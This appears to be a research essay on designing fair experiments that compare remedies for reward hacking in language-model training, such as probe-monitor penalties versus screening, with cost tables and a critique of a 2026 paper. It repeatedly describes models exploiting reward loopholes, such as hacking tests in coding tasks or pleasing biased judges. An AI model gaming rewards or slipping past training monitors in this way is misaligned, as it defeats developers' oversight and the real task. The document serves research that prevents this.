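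A ranking that holds across seeds may still change with the model. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight post-training alignment algorithms, including DPO and KTO, on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It used the same software for all of its roughly 240 training runs and found that the ranking of the algorithms inverted with model size.

### Choosing a method for each environment

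In the four-variant example, a team that used the best technique for each variant would average 78.5, or 10.5 points more than B. *AUTOENV* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of gain on 36 automatically generated text environments. It compared four methods in which an agent reviews its attempts and then improves its own prompt or code. These are general learning methods, not alignment techniques.

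| Choice of method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No learning | 39.41% |
| Best single method, used everywhere | 42.40% |
| Best method for each environment | 47.75% |

Choosing the best method separately for each environment added 5.35 points to the best single method, more than that method had gained over no learning. But Zhang and colleagues chose the best methods using the same scores that they report, so luck inflates that gain. We can roughly estimate by how much from the agent without learning, whose average score across environments had a standard deviation of 0.42 points between runs. If the noise is independent across environments, a three-run average for a single environment has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The best of four equally good methods would then look about 1.5 points better than it is. Randomness in the learning would add to that, so the true gain could be well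 below 5.35 points.

Adding methods brings diminishing gains. In a separate experiment on six environments with another model, going from four methods to eight raised the best achievable average by only 1.23 points. The best single method gained 8 points over no learning on those six environments, compared with 3 points on all 36. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fixed method helps less as environments become more varied, though the change of model may explain part of the drop.

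Researchers could fairly estimate the gain from choosing a method for each environment by making the choice on one set of levels and scoring it on another. Developers could benefit from that gain only where they know the environment. That is realistic in training, where a team could screen flagged answers in medical chats and penalise them in coding problems. It is much harder after release, when the same model has to handle whatever users ask.

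## A protocol for comparing alignment techniques

A comparison can fail before training starts, if the environment produces no behavior for the techniques to suppress, or after training ends, if someone picks a scoring rule to suit the results. The steps below are in the order a team would take them, and each guards against a particular mistake.

### State the claim

The team should first write down what it wants to show and where the result is meant to apply. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes demonstrations, which show that something is possible, from scientific studies, which test a hypothesis under controlled conditions. A team that trains one model with a new remedy and sees no hacking has a demonstration, but no evidence yet that the remedy beats another one.

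The same guide distinguishes an algorithm from a fully specified algorithm, in which every setting has a value. "Penalties work better than screening" is about a whole class of techniques, so no single experiment can establish it. A testable claim would be that a 3-point penalty with a given probe leaves fewer runs hacking after 400 steps than screening with the same probe, on LeetCode problems that Qwen3-4B solves 20% of the time. Writing this claim down before the experiment keeps researchers from broadening it after they see the results.

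### Admit an environment only if it can answer the question

The bad behaviour should be rare at the start. If the model already misbehaves often, the experiment doesn't separate preventing the behaviour from removing it, and the model may simply have misunderstood its instructions. The medical chat built by Wong and colleagues doesn't meet this condition, because the model sometimes agreed with a wrong diagnosis before any training. They therefore compared hacking rates there instead of counting the runs in which the model hacked, which is reasonable as long as the claim is changed to match.

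The behaviour also has to appear once training starts. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes failed attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning, mainly in Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In an environment like that, every remedy gives the same result as no remedy. The team can check for this problem with a few pilot runs without any remedy before running the full comparison.

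Honest performance must have room to improve even with the loophole closed. Otherwise, a technique that stopped the model from learning anything would look perfect, with no hacking and no loss of performance. Low scores should also reflect real difficulty. A broken task encourages hacking under every technique because no honest answer can pass. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using model-based judges to examine tasks that no attempt had solved and determine whether the task was hard, the requirements were unclear, the environment was broken or the grading was wrong.

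Finally, the team must be able to measure the true reward, which *Countdown-Code* explains is hard to do in an environment with a realistic loophole. Ordinary mathematics problems have exact answers but almost nothing to exploit, while large agentic environments have loopholes but need expensive judgements to score. The paper's number puzzles have both an exact answer and a loophole.

Where no exact check exists, researchers can plant a known flaw in the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine scores from a trusted judge with scores from a judge they have biased towards answers that praise themselves. The trusted judge still needs checking. Wong and colleagues' own judges agreed with people on 96% of 50 medical answers, but on only 88.5% of the factual claims in the biographies. Errors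 of that size could hide a small difference between techniques.

### Train some models without the loophole

Wong and colleagues compare their remedies with three baselines: the untrained model, models trained on the loophole without a remedy, and models trained with the loophole closed. The last baseline estimates how much the model could have learned without hacking. In the biography task, the best judge package ended the hacking, but only 32% of the claims in the resulting biographies were correct. That is better than the 23% before training and the 11% in unmonitored runs, so the package would look like a complete fix if we left out the last baseline, where models reached 49%.

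*Right in the Right Way* (2026) includes a similar control, a model trained on the true reward, for the Countdown-Code puzzles. Two methods that ignored the test result hacked little but hardly improved at the puzzles. The paper's own method, which combines the test result with a reward learned from demonstrations, also hacked little and nearly matched the control. In the paper's version of the puzzles, 10% of the demonstrations contained hacks, compared with about 1.2% in the original, so hacking rates are not comparable across the two papers.

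### Cross the conditions and remove incidental advantages

Every technique should run in every variant, so that no technique looks better only because it ran in an easier one. The variants should include at least two versions each of the starting states, the difficulty, the starting model and the loophole, because a single version can't show whether that factor changes how the techniques compare. With two versions of each, testing every combination takes 16 environments. A smaller design uses one reference environment and variants that each change one factor, but it will miss changes in the techniques' ranking that occur only when two factors change together.

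Some techniques also come with advantages that have little to do with how they are supposed to work.

| Possible advantage | Control |
|---|---|
| Easier problems or a warm-up | Give every technique the same problems, in the same order |
| Extra clean examples | Give the rival the same examples |
| A starting model that improves under almost any reward | Train it with random rewards |
| A monitor that changes training even when its flags carry no information | Use a monitor that flags answers at random |
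| More updates or more computing | Match one of them and report both |

### Tune every technique equally

Wong and colleagues chose their training settings on the coding environment, then used the same settings for every remedy in all three environments. This takes little compute and prevents anyone from tuning a favoured remedy more than the others. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) developed a fuller version of the idea in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*. They try each setting in all the environments with a few runs, put the scores on a common scale, and pick the setting with the best average. They then rerun the algorithm with that setting and many more seeds.

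They were responding to how often small studies rank algorithms incorrectly when researchers tune separately for each environment. They ran four algorithms 250 times at every setting to establish the correct ranking, then simulated 10,000 papers that used fewer runs. On Acrobot, where a two-link pendulum has to swing its tip above a given height, 47% of the simulated papers with three runs reported the wrong ranking, as did 22% of those with 30 runs. On Cartpole, the figures were 7% with three runs and 0% with 30.

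Using one setting everywhere can also expose a fragile technique. In one example, sharing a setting across six environments left the ranking unchanged, but a deep Q-learning agent did worse than random behaviour in two of them. This test is useful for developers who can't measure the true reward and so can't retune a penalty for each new environment. Developers who will retune each time should instead compare techniques tuned separately for each environment.

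### Fix the analysis, then test and publish

Before the main runs, the team should write down its seeds, scoring set-ups, rule for combining the results and definition of failure. Wong and colleagues, for example, count a coding run as hacking if hacks outnumber correct answers, or if the model's accuracy falls below half of what it was before training. Without the second condition, a model that had learned to write only wrong answers would count as a success for the remedy. The team should also list its environments in advance, because dropping some after seeing the results favours those that went well.

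The team then tests the techniques on held-out environments and reports how much these differ from the ones used for tuning. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes new examples from the same source and examples of a different kind. In Procgen, a set of video games with generated levels, agents train on 200 levels and are then tested on the full range of levels from the same generator. New LeetCode problems with the same loophole are a similar test, while a medical chat is a harder test in a different domain.

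The published results should give each technique's score in each environment for every seed, including the environments where the favoured technique lost. Readers can then apply their own weights to the environments.

### What it costs

Suppose a team wants to compare five remedies in six variants with five seeds each, or 150 runs in total. The variants could be a reference environment, four that each change one thing (the prompts, the difficulty, the starting model or the loophole), and one that combines easier problems with the new starting model. In December 2025, a run with a probe in the early version of the coding environment cost about $60, so the 150 runs would cost about $9,000.

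Controls and tuning add to the bill.

| Part of the experiment | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five remedies, six variants, five seeds | 150 | $9,000 |
| No remedy, six variants, five seeds | 30 | $1,800 |
| Loophole closed, five variants, five seeds | 25 | $1,500 |
| Tuning: three settings per remedy, three seeds, one variant | 45 | $2,700 |
| Total | 250 | $15,000 |

The closed-loophole control needs only five variants because the variant with a different loophole becomes the same as the reference once the loophole is closed, provided the prompts match.

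The bill for the December study suggests leaving a margin in the budget. A request on the funding site Manifund lists $7,025 for renting processors and $884 for calls to the judge. The roughly 50 published runs would have cost about $3,000 at $60 each, so much of the money probably went on pilots and failed attempts. The cost per run may have fallen since then, because Wong and colleagues' later runs took 8 to 12 GPU-hours, compared with about 17 for the earlier runs with a probe, but a larger model would cost far more.

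Even $15,000 buys only a coarse ranking. If each run either hacks or doesn't, five seeds per remedy are enough to distinguish four hacked runs from none (p = 0.048), but not four from one (p = 0.21). Five remedies also make ten pairs, or 60 comparisons across the six variants, so the team should specify in advance the few comparisons that matter to its claim.

### What to cut first

The first remedies to drop are those the claim doesn't mention. Going from five remedies to three saves 60 runs. In simulations by Jordan and colleagues, comparing fewer algorithms also made the best one easier to identify, unless the top algorithms performed similarly.

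After that, the team can drop variants that resemble one another. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) studied how well a small selection of data sets preserves a ranking of models. One simple method repeatedly adds the data set least like those already chosen. For classifying time series, the best method needed only five of 112 data sets to produce a ranking that had a 0.95 correlation with the full one. For recommender systems, careful selection was barely better than picking at random. Nobody has shown that a few variants can stand in for many when comparing alignment techniques, so a team that cuts variants should also narrow its claim.

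Seeds and controls should go last. The table includes both controls but leaves out tuning.

| Design | Runs | Cost | What it can still support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three remedies, six variants, five seeds | 145 | $8,700 | Large differences among the three in each variant |
| Three remedies, three variants, five seeds | 75 | $4,500 | The same, for fewer conditions |
| Two remedies, two variants, ten seeds | 80 | $4,800 | Whether one suspected reversal is real, if the gaps are large |
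| Two remedies, one variant, five seeds | 20 | $1,200 | A very large difference in that environment only |

The third design is often the best value on a small budget. Ten seeds can be enough to establish a difference of eight hacked runs versus two, and developers learn more from a confirmed reversal than from a vague ranking of many techniques.

### Benchmarks or explanations

Some researchers doubt that ranking techniques should be the main aim. Jordan and colleagues surveyed 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers from a major 2022 conference and found that 91% compared performance on benchmarks, while only 35% tested how an algorithm works. To estimate how many runs a reliable ranking needs, they ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple environments, then simulated smaller studies. They concluded that researchers shouldn't trust the usual confidence intervals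 with fewer than 100 seeds. When weights are chosen so that no algorithm can win through a favourable weighting, finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more, unless one dominates everywhere.

They also object that a benchmark shows which algorithm did well but not why. As an alternative, they tested whether methods for exploring a small maze improve an agent's behaviour everywhere or only in the places it usually visits. They measured how far the agent's value estimates were from the best possible ones across the whole maze. Restarting the agent in rarely visited places improved its behaviour over more of the maze, much as starting it at random did. This result helps predict when restarts will be useful elsewhere, which a score from one starting point couldn't do.

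Supporters of shared benchmarks have two good replies. Gusev and Zaytsev point out that when every team picks its own tasks, a technique may appear to lead because of the tasks chosen. A shared suite prevents teams from choosing the tasks used to test their own technique. Benchmarks can also need less computation than Jordan and colleagues suggest. The 2024 method of Patterson and colleagues gave stable conclusions with few runs, and they used it to show that two common ways of adding random exploration made no meaningful difference across a suite of 28 environments.

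The two camps are closer than they sound. Martha White and Adam White co-wrote both papers, and Jordan and colleagues still want benchmarks to check that an idea works outside a carefully controlled experiment. Their figure of 1,000 seeds comes from comparisons between methods that perform similarly, averaged over many environments. A handful of seeds is enough if one remedy stops hacking in every run and the other never does.

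The choice of experiment for comparing alignment techniques should depend on what the developer has to decide. A developer choosing between penalty and screening for one known environment needs a direct comparison there, while one whose environment nobody has tested needs to know why results differ across environments. Testing a fourth environment would add another result to the conflicting ones from the medical chat and the biographies, but matching the monitors' error rates in those two could show why they differ.

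To explain results when a full run takes a lot of compute, Jordan and colleagues suggest freezing an algorithm partway through training, changing one part, running it briefly and then restoring the original. Similarly, a team could take a model that has just begun to hack and train copies of it for a few steps under each remedy. This would measure how well each remedy stops hacking that has already begun, but not how well it prevents hacking from starting.

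### Must one policy be best in every variant?

Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose a condition for any benchmark with several variants. There should be one policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal in all of them, in training and in the test:

$$R_\theta(\pi^*) \ge R_\theta(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every variant } \theta$$

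where $R_\theta$ is the average reward in variant $\theta$. Image recognition meets this condition without effort, since a darker picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. Changing the background of a video game usually meets it too. Changing gravity in a robot simulator may not. If the robot senses only the positions and speeds of its joints at that moment, it can't tell which gravity applies, and the best movement differs.

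Suppose going left earns a reward of 1 in the first environment variant and 0 in the second, and going right earns the reverse. If the agent can't tell the variants apart, every mixture of left and right averages 0.5 over the two, so good and bad learning methods get the same score. If the agent can see which variant it is in, a good method can earn 1 in both.

Irpan and Song therefore want the policy to receive everything it needs to choose the best action. Designers can reveal the hidden detail or let the policy use its history to work it out. Irpan and Song concede that a policy with a good average may be enough when the aim is robustness. If the agent in the example could also wait and earn 0.7 in either variant, waiting would be the best choice on average but not optimal in either variant.

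The 2021 survey rejects a single requirement of this kind. It allows policies to use their history, but argues that no one assumption about shared structure holds for all generalisation problems, and that their aims may conflict. It recommends separate benchmarks for particular challenges. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) shows that a related idea can still be useful in training. Its method looks for a representation from which one rule predicts the best action in all the training environments. This method did better than standard ones on unseen grid worlds and on doors with unfamiliar physical properties.

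In comparisons of remedies for reward hacking, whether a set of variants satisfies the principle depends on which reward defines the best policy. Under the proxy reward, the best policy changes between variants because hacking is rewarded where the loophole is open and fails where it is closed, whereas under the true reward an honest solution is best in both. It is therefore sensible to apply the principle to the true reward, and teams need not apply it to the proxy. The principle would rule out a pair of variants in which one user permits changes to the tests and another forbids them, unless the prompt tells the model which user it has.

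### Judging a published claim

Readers can turn the same steps into questions. In their November 2026 paper, Wong and colleagues recommend screening flagged answers, rather than penalising them, when the monitor is a probe.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the claim stay within the tests? | No. The advice is for large-scale training, but the tests used one small model that answered without reasoning first. The paper acknowledges this limit. |
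| Were the environments suitable? | The coding environment was. In the medical chat, the model already misbehaved before training. |
| Are there good controls? | Yes. They include closed loopholes and, for coding, simulated monitors no better than chance. |
| Was the tuning equal? | The training settings were the same throughout. In the coding comparison, penalty and screening also used the same probe threshold. |
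| Did the team fix its choices beforehand? | Only partly. It chose the length of training after seeing when runs settled, and used data from the medical and biography tasks to set those probes' thresholds. |
| Are there enough seeds? | Ten are enough for large differences, but probably not for the small gap in the biography task. |
| Does the ranking hold elsewhere? | Screening did better in the medical chat and slightly worse in the biography task. |
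| Can others check it? | Yes. The environments are public, and a user of the December code reports on Manifund that it replicates. |

The paper is good evidence that screening with a probe is worth trying, but weak evidence that it will beat a penalty in a new environment, since their ranking may have changed in one of the three environments tested. A developer with a different model could run both remedies and the two controls in their own environment, with ten seeds each. Those 40 runs would cost about $2,400 for a model as small as Qwen3-4B.
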